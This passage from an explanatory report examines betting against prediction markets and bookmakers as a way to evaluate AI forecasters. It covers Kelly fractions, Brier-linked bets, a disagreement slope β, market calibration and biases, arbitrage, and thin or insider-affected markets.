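| 1/2 | 40% | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.2% | +8% |
| 1/4 | 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | +2.0% | +4% |
| 1/8 | 10% | 1.1 | 0.9 | +1.5% | +2% |

Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction λ of Kelly is the same as staking full Kelly on the belief λp + (1 − λ)q, a weighted average of the model's probability p and the price q. A quarter is the best fraction in this case because it makes that belief 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is the true chance.

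The fraction of Kelly a bettor chooses can therefore reflect how much they trust the forecast relative to the market, as well as how cautious they are. Under certain assumptions, Beygelzimer and colleagues show that if the forecast rests on t independent observations and the market price on t′, the right fraction is t/(t + t′). For example, a bettor with 10 observations should bet a quarter of the Kelly stake if the market has 30. Bill Benter built a computer model to bet on Hong Kong horse races. According to Grady and colleagues, he combined his model's probabilities with the public's and then bet only a fraction of Kelly, because his estimates could still be wrong.

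Someone who doesn't know how far to trust a model can limit losses by splitting the bankroll. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest starting with half the weight on the forecast and half on the market price. A Kelly bettor who accepts the market price doesn't bet, so the second half stays in cash and the plan loses at most half the bankroll, whatever the outcomes. In the rate-cut case, ten bets with six wins would leave 53% of the bankroll, compared with 5% under full Kelly.

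### Proportional bets and the Brier score

The bet that matches the Brier score is simpler. The bettor buys 2(p − q) contracts, where a negative number means selling Yes, or equivalently buying No. With y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, each contract earns y − q, so the profit is 2(p − q)(y − q). Expanding the squares shows that

2(p − q)(y − q) = [(q − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − q)²

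The bracketed part is the score gap. The last term is the squared disagreement between model and market, which can't be negative, so proportional betting always earns at least the score gap, before costs.

| | Rate cut (60% chance) | No cut (40% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market's Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model's Brier score | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Score gap | +0.24 | −0.56 | −0.08 |
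| Squared disagreement | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| **Profit** | **+0.40** | **−0.40** | **+0.08** |

The model's Brier score is 0.08 worse than the market's, but its bets gain 0.08 on average. It pays 0.40 for 0.8 contracts, so that gain is an expected return of 20%. If the true chance had been the 90% the model stated, the expected return would have been 80%.

The extra term arises because a Brier score penalizes the model for overshooting the true probability, while a contract priced at 0.50 costs the same whether the buyer believes 60% or 90%. An exaggerated p only makes the bettor buy more contracts, which raises the expected profit as long as the true probability is on the same side of the price as p.

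The identity holds for each outcome as well as on average, so an auditor can apply it to recorded forecasts without knowing the true chances. The auditor can also divide each term by the money spent to split a return into a part from accuracy and a part from disagreement.

### The general theorem

Gu and colleagues extend this result to every proper scoring rule and to markets with any number of outcomes. Take the scoring rule in the form where higher is better, and let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who reports p when p is the true probability. For the Brier score, with its sign reversed, G(p) = −p(1 − p), and for the log score G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). For any strictly proper rule G is a convex curve, bending upwards everywhere. Gu and colleagues define the "proper" bet as the difference between the slope of G at p and its slope at q, and prove that

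expected profit = score gap + Bregman divergence − liquidity loss

The Bregman divergence is the height of the curve at q above its tangent line at p. The curve bends upwards, so this height is never negative. For the Brier score, it is (p − q)².

For the log score, the theorem gives a different bet from Kelly's. The bet is ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[q/(1 − q)] contracts, which is 2.20 in the rate-cut case. Its expected profit is 0.22, the sum of a log-score gap of −0.29 and a divergence of 0.51. A Kelly bettor with the same forecast and score gap typically loses a quarter of the bankroll. The two results are compatible because the expected profit is money from a bet whose size ignores the bankroll, while Kelly growth is measured by the logarithm of a bankroll that compounds.

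Liquidity loss is the extra amount a bettor pays because buying moves the price. Suppose sellers offer 60 contracts at 0.50 and the next 40 at 0.53. Buying 100 costs 51.20 instead of 50, so the liquidity loss is 1.20. The loss is small for small bets in a busy market.

A price that rises as the model buys can also cancel the gain from disagreement entirely. Some prediction markets have used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and sets its price by a formula. In the version that matches the Brier score, the price would rise steadily from 0.50 to 0.90 as the model bought its 0.8 contracts. The average price is 0.70, so the purchase costs 0.56 instead of 0.40. The extra 0.16 equals the squared disagreement, and it lowers the expected profit from 0.08 to −0.08, which equals the score gap. Gu and colleagues prove that the extra cost cancels the gain from disagreement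 for every market maker of this family, recovering an older result by the economist Robin Hanson.

Kalshi and Polymarket now match buyers with sellers in an order book, though Polymarket previously used an automated market maker. Small bettors on such an exchange can buy at close to the quoted price, no matter how extreme their forecast is. Profit there is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than profit against an automated market maker would be.

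### Why the size of each bet matters

Gu and colleagues also prove that their bet is nearly the only one with its guarantee. If another betting rule uses only p and q and differs from the proper bet by more than a change of scale or buying equal amounts of every outcome, it loses money on average in some case where the forecaster beats the market on the chosen score. The proof compares the rules as the forecast approaches the price, because two rules that differ only when p is far from q could both have the guarantee.

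The theorem is not very informative for a single yes/no question, because all bets on the model's side of the price differ only in scale. With several questions, the relative sizes of the bets matter. Suppose ten contracts each cost 0.50. On nine of them, the model's probability is 52% and the true chance is 45%. On the tenth, both are 90%. Averaged over the ten questions, the model's expected Brier score is about 0.014 better than the market's. Yet buying one contract on each question has an expected loss of 0.05 in total, because the first nine lose 0.45 and the tenth earns 0.40. Proportional bets have an expected gain of about 0.30, since they stake 20 times as much on the tenth question as on each of the others.

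A model that is more accurate than the market can therefore fail to profit under the one-contract rule from the start of the report. The rule is still useful because it limits the harm from a few wildly wrong forecasts, but an auditor who finds a loss with equal stakes can't conclude that the score gap was negative. Gu and colleagues also compared stake-sizing rules on thousands of recorded AI forecasts and ran a small live trial with real money.

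They also prove that, if trading is free, a score is strictly proper if and only if some betting rule makes money on average whenever the forecast differs from the market price and scores at least as well as it. A score that rewards exaggeration has no such betting rule, because a forecaster can beat the market on it with forecasts that are no use to a bettor.

### An accurate forecaster who loses with Kelly

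To show that Kelly betting lacks this guarantee, Gu and colleagues construct a market with three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | True chance | Market price | Forecast | Contracts bought per unit of bankroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

With several outcomes and no costs, the Kelly bettor divides the whole bankroll among them in proportion to the forecast. Starting with a bankroll of 1, the bettor spends 0.64 on A at a price of 0.80, which buys 0.8 contracts, and buys contracts on the other outcomes in the same way. The forecast beats the market on the Brier score because its squared distance from the true chances is 0.918, compared with 0.980 for the market. But the expected bankroll after one bet is only 0.72, a loss of 28%, and the typical loss is 47%.

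Gu and colleagues correctly attribute the loss to Kelly's assumption that the forecast is true, but the example also depends on which score defines accuracy. The forecaster's log score is much worse than the market's (−2.73 against −2.09). Both badly underrate outcome C, which has an 80% chance; the market gives it 10% and the forecaster 4%. The forecaster's lower probability adds little to the squared error, but it multiplies the Kelly bettor's wealth by 0.4 if C happens. A forecaster with a better expected log score than the market could not have lost this way, because the difference between the two expected scores is the bettor's expected growth rate.

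The same thing can happen in a yes/no market when a model is overconfident. Suppose the price is 0.80, the true chance is 90% and the model's probability is 99%. The model is slightly closer to the true chance than the market is, so its expected Brier score is slightly better. Full Kelly betting still shrinks the bankroll by about 10% per bet, because it stakes 95% of the bankroll on an event that fails to happen one time in ten. A better Brier score than the market's is therefore not enough to justify full Kelly stakes, especially for a model that gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

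### One number for the value of disagreement

The worked case suggests a direct way to describe a model's record against the market. The model disagreed with the price by 40 points, and the truth lay 10 points away from the price in the same direction, so a quarter of the disagreement was justified. Over many questions, the slope on disagreement, β, measures this share:

β = average of (p − q)(y − q) ÷ average of (p − q)²

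β is the slope of the line through the origin that best predicts the outcome minus the price from the model's probability minus the price. If β is 1, the model's disagreements with the price are the right size on average. If β is 0, they carry no information, and if it is negative, the price tends to be wrong in the opposite direction from the one the model suggests. If β is above 1, the model's probabilities differ too little from the price.

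A few lines of algebra give several thresholds that Gu and colleagues don't state. Let A be the average of (p − q)². The average profit from proportional bets is 2βA, which is positive when β is above 0. Subtracting A gives the average score gap, (2β − 1)A, which is positive when β is above ½.

The Kelly threshold takes one more step. A bettor at fraction λ buys n = λ(p − q)/[q(1 − q)] contracts per unit of bankroll, so a bet changes the logarithm of wealth by about n(y − q) − n²(y − q)²/2. When the true chance is close to the price, (y − q)² averages about q(1 − q), and the expected growth is roughly

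λ/[q(1 − q)] × [(p − q)(p\* − q) − (λ/2)(p − q)²]

Average growth over questions at similar prices is positive when β is above λ/2. It is largest when λ equals β, so the best fraction of the full Kelly stake to bet is the share of the model's disagreement with the market that outcomes bear out. If prices vary a lot, questions priced near 0 or 1 count for more in the average because q(1 − q) is small there, and β would need to be calculated with the same weighting.

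| Test | Condition | Rate-cut case, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional bets profit | β above 0 | Gain of 0.08 |
| Quarter Kelly grows | β above about 1/8 | +2.0% per bet |
| Half Kelly grows | β above about 1/4 | −0.2% per bet |
| Full Kelly grows | β above about 1/2 | −25% per bet |
| Brier score beats the market's | β above 1/2 | 0.08 worse |

The approximation is good for the smaller stakes, even with a 40-point disagreement. For full Kelly, it gives log growth of −0.16, but the true figure is −0.29, so overbetting on large disagreements is worse than the approximation implies.

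The bold forecaster in the first table has a β of 0.22, which fits with it making money despite a worse Brier score than the market's. The cautious forecaster's β is 3, so outcomes differed from the price by three times as much as it predicted, though with only five questions this is mostly luck.

β is also the best weight to give a model when combining it with the market. Among all blends of the form wp + (1 − w)q, the one with w equal to β has the lowest Brier score on the same questions. Alur and colleagues estimated such a weight by regressing outcomes on the price and their system's forecast, with the two weights forced to be non-negative and add up to 1. On questions from the liquid market where their system did worse than the price, the forecast got roughly a third of the weight. That is between 0 and ½, where a model adds information but isn't accurate enough to replace the price.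 On ForecastBench's market questions, their system got most of the weight, and adding the price didn't improve on its forecasts.

*ForecastGym* (2026), a live test of forecasting agents, reports a less encouraging result. The average forecast of four models had a Brier score of 0.224 across all forecasting stages. An equal blend of that average and the market price scored 0.205, a blend with a fifth of the weight on the models scored 0.200, and the market alone scored 0.199. These figures are consistent with a β very close to zero. The blends improved as the market's weight rose because the market's forecast was better, and there is little sign that the models contributed anything.

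### What a profit does and doesn't establish

A β of 0.25 can produce a profitable betting record, with an average return of 20% per bet in the rate-cut case. But a person who took the model's 90% at face value would also be willing to pay 0.75 for the contract, and would lose 0.15 on average. Profit at a price of 0.50 shows only that the true probability tends to be on the same side of that price as the model's probability. A better estimate is q + β(p − q), which here is 60%. Someone who uses the model for a decision other than betting, such as whether to refinance a loan, needs that corrected probability and can't get it just from knowing that the bets made money.

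A positive β also doesn't prove that the model has any information about the events. Hubáček and Šír imagine a market where the true value, the price and the bettor's estimate are three independent random numbers. Of the six possible orderings, four lead the bettor to the profitable side. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, β is exactly ½, so the bettor is as inaccurate as the market and still makes money. The market has to set its price first, and the bettor gains whenever the random estimate falls on the same side of that price as the true value.

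Real prices are much better than random numbers, but the same thing can happen on a smaller scale. If a market's prices were systematically too extreme, a program that always answered 50% would have a positive β. To rule this out, an auditor can correct the prices for known biases and check whether the model's forecasts still help. Hubáček and Šír instead treat such biases as an opportunity, and recommend training betting models to make errors that are less correlated with the market's, even if this makes the models somewhat less accurate.

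Trading costs raise the β a model needs to profit. If every contract costs c more than the midpoint price and the model always disagrees with the market by the same amount d, a bet breaks even when β equals c/d. With a cost of one cent, β must exceed 0.025 for disagreements of 40 points but 0.25 for disagreements of 4 points. A model that is right about many small differences may therefore never profit from them, while one with fewer but larger disagreements can profit even if its judgment is much less reliable.

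β is an average, so it can also hide differences between kinds of questions. A model might have a β of 1 on weather and −0.5 on politics, and its overall figure would depend mostly on where it disagreed with the market by the largest amounts. Estimating β separately for each field requires more data but gives a better idea of when to trust the model.

### Forecasts that change over time

Many questions stay open for weeks, during which both p and q change. Gu and colleagues describe two ways to bet on a changing forecast. A bettor can make a new proper bet at each date and hold all of them until the event resolves, so profit depends on the true chance. Or the bettor can adjust a single position at each date and profit from price changes. The same decomposition holds for this second method, with the next market price in place of the truth. If the bettor buys the rate-cut contract at 0.50 and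 sells it at 0.70, the trade makes a profit even if no cut follows. That profit is evidence that the model can predict price changes, which may or may not come from better information about interest rates.

*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) proposes making the forecasters bet against each other instead. Two models start with equal bankrolls and bet by Kelly's criterion at the price where the amount one would buy equals the amount the other would sell. When neither holds earlier bets, that price is the average of their probabilities weighted by bankroll, as Beygelzimer and colleagues had shown. The models trade again whenever their forecasts change, taking existing bets into account.

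In Beuoy's example, Bob and Alice forecast a basketball game at the start of each quarter, with $50 each.

| Start of quarter | Bob's chance of a home win | Alice's chance of a home win | Betting price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 66% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Alice and Bob both have an average Brier score of 0.145 if the home team wins, since each said 80% twice and 50% twice, but they finish the betting contest with different amounts. Bob first stakes $21.43 on the home team at 65%, then lowers his forecast to Alice's 50% and loses about $5 as the price falls. In the third quarter he bets against the home team while Alice says 80%, and he loses again when he raises his forecast to match hers. He finishes with $40.55 and Alice with $59.45. Since they agree by the last quarter, they have closed out all their bets, and the result of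 the game doesn't change what either of them has.

Beuoy interprets each forecaster's share of the money as the probability that their model is the correct one. Bob and Alice begin at 50% each and end at 41% and 59%. The interpretation works because Kelly betting changes wealth in the same way that Bayes' theorem changes beliefs. If a bettor gave an event probability p and it happens, their share is multiplied by p divided by the market's probability. Bayes' theorem updates the probability of a hypothesis by the same formula. These probabilities are relative to the other models in the contest, so a model can end with nearly all the money and still be worse than a real market.

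To test the method, Beuoy simulated a game won by the first side to reach 100 points with a two-point lead. In each of 10,000 games, a correct and an incorrect model updated their forecasts as the score changed. Beuoy counted how often each evaluation method rated the correct model as better.

| Error in the incorrect model | Kelly bankroll | Average log score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
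| Gives Team A 53% of points; truth is 50% | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Gives Team A 50% of points; truth is 53% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Reads too much into the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Adjusts to a variable with no predictive value | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

The bankroll was much better than average scores at detecting models whose forecasts moved without good reason, because an opponent profits when an unjustified change reverses. It was worse in the second row, probably because average scores mostly reflected who won. The model that favors Team A more throughout will usually score better if Team A wins. Team A wins about half of games when the sides are equal and about 80% when it wins 53% of points. Those rates nearly match the average scores' results in the first two rows.

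Beuoy also ran sequences of games, carrying each model's bankroll from one game to the next. After one game, the bankroll was the most accurate method in 50 of 110 combinations of correct and incorrect point probabilities, average scores were the most accurate in 46, and the rest were tied. After five games, the bankroll led in 98 combinations and average scores in 11. After 50 games, the two methods tied in 47 combinations and average scores led in two.

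A single surprising play can still move the bankroll a lot. Beuoy matched his basketball model against FiveThirtyEight's over 84 games and more than 31,000 plays in the 2023 playoffs. Near the end of one game, FiveThirtyEight's model gave the Boston Celtics a 19% chance of winning and Beuoy's gave them 5%. Boston scored at the buzzer, and FiveThirtyEight's share of the money jumped from 47% to 69%.

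Betting has no advantage over the average log score when each model makes only one forecast per question. If two models start with equal bankrolls, the ratio of their final wealth is then the product of the probabilities one gave to the actual outcomes, divided by the same product for the other. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between their total log scores, so the model with more money always has the better average log score. The extra accuracy in Beuoy's simulation comes from the order and timing of repeated forecasts on one game, where averaging gives equal weight to nearly 200 forecasts of a single result. The method may therefore help to compare language models that update an election forecast every week.

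## How good market prices and bookmaker odds are as a yardstick

The meaning of a betting test's result depends on how good the market's prices are. A model that knows a lot can still lose money if the prices are good. Prices on Polymarket and Kalshi are good on average, but they have regular errors that a bettor could exploit with no information about the events, so a model could also make money there without knowing much.

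### What a 70-cent price has meant

To check the calibration of both exchanges, Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts, up to the end of 2025. Le grouped the trades by subject, size and time left until the contract closed, and for each group fitted

logit(chance of Yes) = a + b · logit(q)

Prices match how often events happen when a is near 0 and b is 1, but they are too close to 50% when b is above 1. The table uses Le's values of b for Kalshi, ignoring a, to estimate how often a 70-cent contract pays out.

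| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours before | 2–7 days before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Crypto | 70% | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 68% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 68% | 71% | 69% |

Most of these figures are within a few points of 70%. Political prices were too close to 50% at nearly every horizon, and Le found the same on Polymarket. Weather prices in the last day were too far from 50%.

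The political prices were informative despite their poor calibration. Their high resolution gave them the best Brier score of the six subjects, 0.119, while the almost perfectly calibrated sports prices scored 0.185.

A program with no information about politics could profit from these prices by moving them further from 50%. If a contract costs 0.70, its true chance of paying out is 83% and the program's forecast is 90%, then the program's slope on disagreement, β, is 0.13/0.20 = 0.65. That is high enough to beat the market's Brier score as well. Against a corrected price of 83%, β would be zero.

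The correction is uncertain, though. Many political contracts depend on the same few elections, and Le estimates that about half of the variation in b between groups is noise. An auditor who corrects prices should estimate the correction from events that came before those in the test.

### The favorite-longshot bias

Bettors have long lost more on unlikely outcomes than on likely ones, a pattern known as the favorite-longshot bias. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found this bias across more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Cheap contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees, while expensive ones earned small profits.

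On Polymarket, the size of the favorite–longshot bias depends on how one averages returns. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026 to calculate what each purchase would have earned if held until the market resolved.

| What gets equal weight | Bought below 10 cents | Bought at 90 cents or more |
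|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Each contract | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Each event, such as an election with many candidates | +4.1% | +0.39% |

The longshot return turns positive in the last row because that row counts each event only once, and events with many contracts tended to have worse longshot returns. The first figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%. Politics and crypto showed the bias whether dollars or contracts had equal weight. Sports did not, which fits Le's finding that sports prices are close to calibrated.

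The bias would barely change a Brier score. Because the contracts are so cheap, the 19.3% loss corresponds to an average error of 0.23 percentage points, which is about 0.000005 when squared. A bettor who bought many longshots would notice the loss, so returns can reveal errors near 0 and 1 that are hard to see in an average score.

### Why prices can differ from beliefs

Even if every trader is rational, the price need not equal their average belief. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) shows this for traders who care only about expected profit. Suppose 100 such traders have $100 each, and a Yes contract costs $0.70 and a No contract $0.30. Everyone who thinks the chance is above 70% spends everything on Yes, and everyone else spends everything on No. If 70 traders buy Yes, their $7,000 buys 10,000 contracts. The other 30 traders' $3,000 also buys 10,000, so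 the two sides match.

The price therefore shows only that 70% of the traders believe the chance is above 70%. Those traders might all believe it is 71% or all be certain the event will happen, and the other 30% might believe it is 69% or 0%. The average belief could be anywhere from 49% to 91%. In general, for a price q, the average belief lies between q² and 2q − q², and the price is the midpoint of that range.

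Limited wealth produces this result because a trader whose probability is slightly above the price bets as much as one who is certain. Risk-averse traders, such as Kelly bettors, bet more when they disagree more with the price, so the strength of their beliefs also affects it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, find that in a broad class of models, prices are usually close to the average belief.

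A contract's price also depends on how long traders must wait for it to settle, because their money is tied up until then. For months, Polymarket traders could spend about $0.96 on a contract that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025. They would earn about 4.2%, but only after most of a year. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, therefore treat a price as the probability multiplied by a discount for waiting. They estimated the discount from contracts that stayed above 90 cents for at least a week and did not later reverse. It implied that traders wanted a return of roughly 3% to 7% a year for tying up their money.

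Among these near-certain contracts, the gap between outcome and price grew by about 1.7 percentage points for every extra 100 days until settlement. Adjusting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of that growth. A model that assigns a probability of 99.9% when the price is 0.96 will score better than the market if the expected outcome occurs, but its bet may earn no more than a savings account.

The same delay could help explain why longshots are too expensive, since a No contract priced at 96 cents puts the matching Yes at 4 cents. Page and Clemen (2013) argue that impatient traders avoid favorites because they cost more to hold, which moves prices toward 50%, and they confirmed the pattern in 1,787 markets. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshot losses were no smaller in events where Polymarket lets traders free some of their money early. They also found losses among experienced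 traders and in markets without fees. Waiting costs seem to explain much of the error in nearly certain contracts that settle far in the future, but not all of the longshot bias. Other explanations are that people overestimate small chances or enjoy a bet with a large prize.

### How costs remove an edge

In the earlier example, the odds on the home side were 2.00, and removing the bookmaker's margin gave a probability of 47.7%. If a model correctly gives the home side 49%, its estimate is more accurate than the market's, but a bet still returns an average of 0.49 × 2.00 = 0.98 per unit staked, a loss of 2%. The bookmaker's margin in the KellyBench football test is 5.3%, about the same as in this example.

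On prediction markets, the spread is a larger share of the price for longshots. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach measured spreads of 13% to 18% of the price on Polymarket contracts below 10 cents. A contract with a midpoint of 8 cents would then cost about 8.5 to 8.7 cents to buy. If the true chance is 8.4% and a model correctly states it, buying the contract would still lose 1% to 4% of the stake on average.

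Removing a bookmaker's margin also requires an assumption about how the bookmaker spread it over the outcomes. In a match with odds of 1.20 on the favorite, 6.50 on a draw and 15.00 on the outsider, the implied probabilities add up to 1.054. Three common methods reduce that sum to 1.

| Method | Favorite | Draw | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide each by the total | 79.1% | 14.6% | 6.3% |
| Subtract the same amount from each | 81.5% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
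| Raise each to the same power (here 1.094) | 81.9% | 12.9% | 5.2% |

The first method assumes that the margin is the same proportion of every price. The other two assume that it is a larger proportion of the price for longshots, as the favorite-longshot bias would suggest. A model that gives the outsider 5.7% is below the market by the first method and above it by the others, so the choice of method can change the sign of a disagreement. It also changes the score gap, but not the profit from a bet at the quoted odds, which is an advantage of testing with bets.

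### Closing odds

Bookmakers change their odds as news and bets come in. The closing odds, the last ones before a match starts, reflect team lineups, late injuries and the views of everyone who bet earlier. They are harder to beat than earlier odds because the bettor needs information that is still missing from the price.

Suppose a bettor takes odds of 2.10 on Tuesday and the odds close at 1.95 on Saturday. With a 5% bookmaker's margin, the closing odds imply a probability of about 48.8%. If that is right, the Tuesday bet has an expected return of 2.6%, while the same bet at the close would lose 4.8% on average. Professional bettors track how often they beat the closing odds because they can detect skill from fewer bets this way than by counting wins. The method assumes the closing odds are accurate.

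Bürgi and colleagues found that Kalshi prices also become more accurate as a market nears its close. But people can trade on these exchanges during the event, so an auditor who wants something like closing odds has to choose a cutoff, such as kickoff.

A simulated bet at early bookmaker odds can also overstate what a bettor could earn. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* notes that traditional sportsbooks often limit or ban customers who keep winning, but Polymarket doesn't.

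### Profits that need no forecast

Sometimes the market itself is open to a Dutch book, which traders call arbitrage. If three candidates trade at 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20 and one of them must win, a trader can buy all three for 0.95 and collect 1.

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for arbitrage on Polymarket in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, a paper at the 2025 conference on Advances in Financial Technologies. They examined 86 million orders and 17,218 yes/no questions that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. They grouped each account's orders within about an hour and calculated the profit on any complete set of outcomes the account had assembled. The total was about $39.6 million. Roughly $10.6 million came from trading Yes and No on one question, and $29 million from trading several outcomes of one event. Less than $0.1 million came from separate markets with a logical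 link, such as who wins an election and by what margin. The most successful account made $2 million.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found only $291,424 in arbitrage for the same period. They counted a complete set only if the trader assembled it within ten minutes. If the trader used a Polymarket tool that converts No contracts into cash and Yes contracts on the other outcomes, the trader had to assemble the set within about ten seconds before using the tool. They also left out trades on a single question, because the Yes and No order books are mirror images. In a week of data with 308 million messages, they found only 20 mismatches between the two.

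The stricter count is probably closer to the riskless profit, although it will miss some slower trades. Prices can move within an hour, so a trader who buys Yes at 0.40 and then No at 0.55 half an hour later has made a successful short-term bet on the price. The trader locked in 5 cents but could have lost money before the second purchase.

Arbitrage can also produce a profit in a test of a model's probabilities. If three outcomes each cost 0.30 and a model with no information assigns each a probability of one third, proportional betting buys equal amounts of all three and always makes a profit. An auditor can catch this by checking whether the prices add up to 1.

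Traders can also profit from when and how they buy. *Who Profits from Prediction Markets? Execution, not Information*, a 2026 paper by Joshua Della Vedova summarized by Quantpedia, splits the returns on 222 million Polymarket trades into two parts: whether the trader picked the winning side, and how good a price the trader got. Ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million in total. About 70% of the automated traders' advantage came from buying earlier, on average more than eight days before the contract settled, compared with about three days for casual traders. The rest came from the spread and better handling of orders.

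These figures show that the share of winning picks is a poor measure of forecasting. A trader who buys at 85 cents must be right 85% of the time to break even, while one who buys at 45 cents makes a profit by being right half the time. The figures don't show that the automated traders lacked information, since someone who repeatedly pays 45 cents for contracts worth 50 has found an error in the price. Being early may also be partly a forecasting skill. Most of the automated accounts lost money, according to The Edge Singapore, but large gains by a few made the group profitable.

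Profit from the spread is a clearer example of earning without forecasting. A trader who offers to buy at $0.60 and sell at $0.62 makes 2 cents whenever others accept both offers, whatever the outcome. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues) found that successful Polymarket users tended to post offers like these, while unsuccessful ones accepted them. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. A betting rule that always pays the asking price excludes this income. A model that posts its own offers could earn it, so its profit would be a weaker test of its probabilities.

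### Thin markets, unclear rules and insiders

Informed traders have little reason to correct a price when hardly any money is on the other side. *Prediction markets and the need for "dumb money" as well as "smart money"* (2024) argues that markets need enough uninformed bettors for informed ones to recover their trading costs. Many contracts lack such bettors. Half of the Kalshi markets in Le's data had 47 trades or fewer.

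*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared statistical election models with Kalshi's prices. None of the models profited in the presidential contests, where traders exchanged more than $200 million. Only one model clearly beat Kalshi, and it did so in House districts, where the contracts were six days old and had less than a thousandth of the money in Kalshi's election markets. A large percentage return there might be very little money, since a bigger bet would move the price.

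Busier markets aren't always more accurate. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found lower forecast errors in markets with wider spreads, possibly because niche questions attract specialists. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports a study of about 2,500 markets by Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang, in which Polymarket was less accurate than Kalshi or the older exchange PredictIt. An auditor should check the calibration of the markets used in a test rather than rely on their trading volume.

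Two contracts on what looks like the same event can also have different rules. Kalshi settles its contract on New York's highest temperature with readings from Central Park, while Polymarket uses readings from LaGuardia Airport. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives this example in a study of more than 100,000 events on ten platforms. Even when contracts were equivalent, their prices differed by 2% to 4% on average after trading costs. A model's probability may therefore differ from one exchange's price by 3 points but match another's.

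A model might also forecast an event correctly and still lose the bet because of how the market settles it. On Polymarket, anyone can propose a result, and if someone challenges it, holders of a digital token vote. Saguillo and colleagues note that a few large holders can sway these votes. They also mention the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, which had two winners when the market could pay out on only one.

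Insiders make prices more accurate but harder to beat. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that longshot bets in military markets won 52% of the time, far more often than their odds implied. This suggests inside knowledge but doesn't prove it. A model that relies on public information may look inaccurate next to a price that reflects inside information. It may also buy a seemingly cheap contract from someone who knows it is worthless. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* argues that regulators should protect informed trading because it makes prices more informative, but exclude contracts that tempt people to influence the event.

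Inside information is a larger problem for some questions than others. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that informed trades moved prices more in markets about a single person or company than in broad ones. It also found that traders bought too much Yes in markets that mostly settled No. A model that leans toward No could profit from this without knowing anything about the individual questions.

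### Which questions have prices

Most of the money is in three fields. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data show the following shares on Polymarket.

| Subject | Share of purchases | Share of money spent |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 16.1% | 36.8% |
| Politics | 9.3% | 28.5% |
| Crypto | 67.2% | 25.2% |
| Culture | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| Finance | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Technology | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Weather | 1.4% | 0.7% |

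Sports made up two thirds of the Kalshi trades in Le's data, so a test that samples contracts at random, or weights them by volume, will mostly measure forecasts of matches and cryptocurrency prices. Doing well on these is weak evidence that a model's probabilities are good for questions that usually have no market, such as a medical diagnosis or whether a company's project will finish on time.

### When the price is still the better number

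A defender of market prices can accept most of these faults. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (Marginal Revolution, 2004) replied to an early version of Manski's argument. It argued that the price only has to predict well, whether or not it equals the average belief, and that Manski hadn't shown that another way of combining people's information would predict better. Researchers writing in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* found that markets also forecast company earnings more accurately than analysts did.

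The reply is convincing for busy markets with clear rules and a result due soon, especially in sports. Someone who has to choose between such a price and the probability from a model with no track record should usually take the price. The reply is weaker for contracts that settle many months ahead, for thin markets and for political prices that nobody has corrected. Even where the price is the better single number, a model with a positive β can still improve it.

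Market prices may also be getting harder to beat. Gebele and colleagues found that the median profit on a conversion trade fell from about $1 in the months up to July 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026, which suggests more competition. Many accounts are already automated. LeCompte's *Prediction Versus Execution* reports that Della Vedova classed 73,935 accounts as bots because they made more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total. That definition doesn't show how many use language models. If many do, prices will already reflect forecasts like those of the model being tested, and a bettor who follows that model will have less to gain.

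## Telling skill from luck and from leaked outcomes

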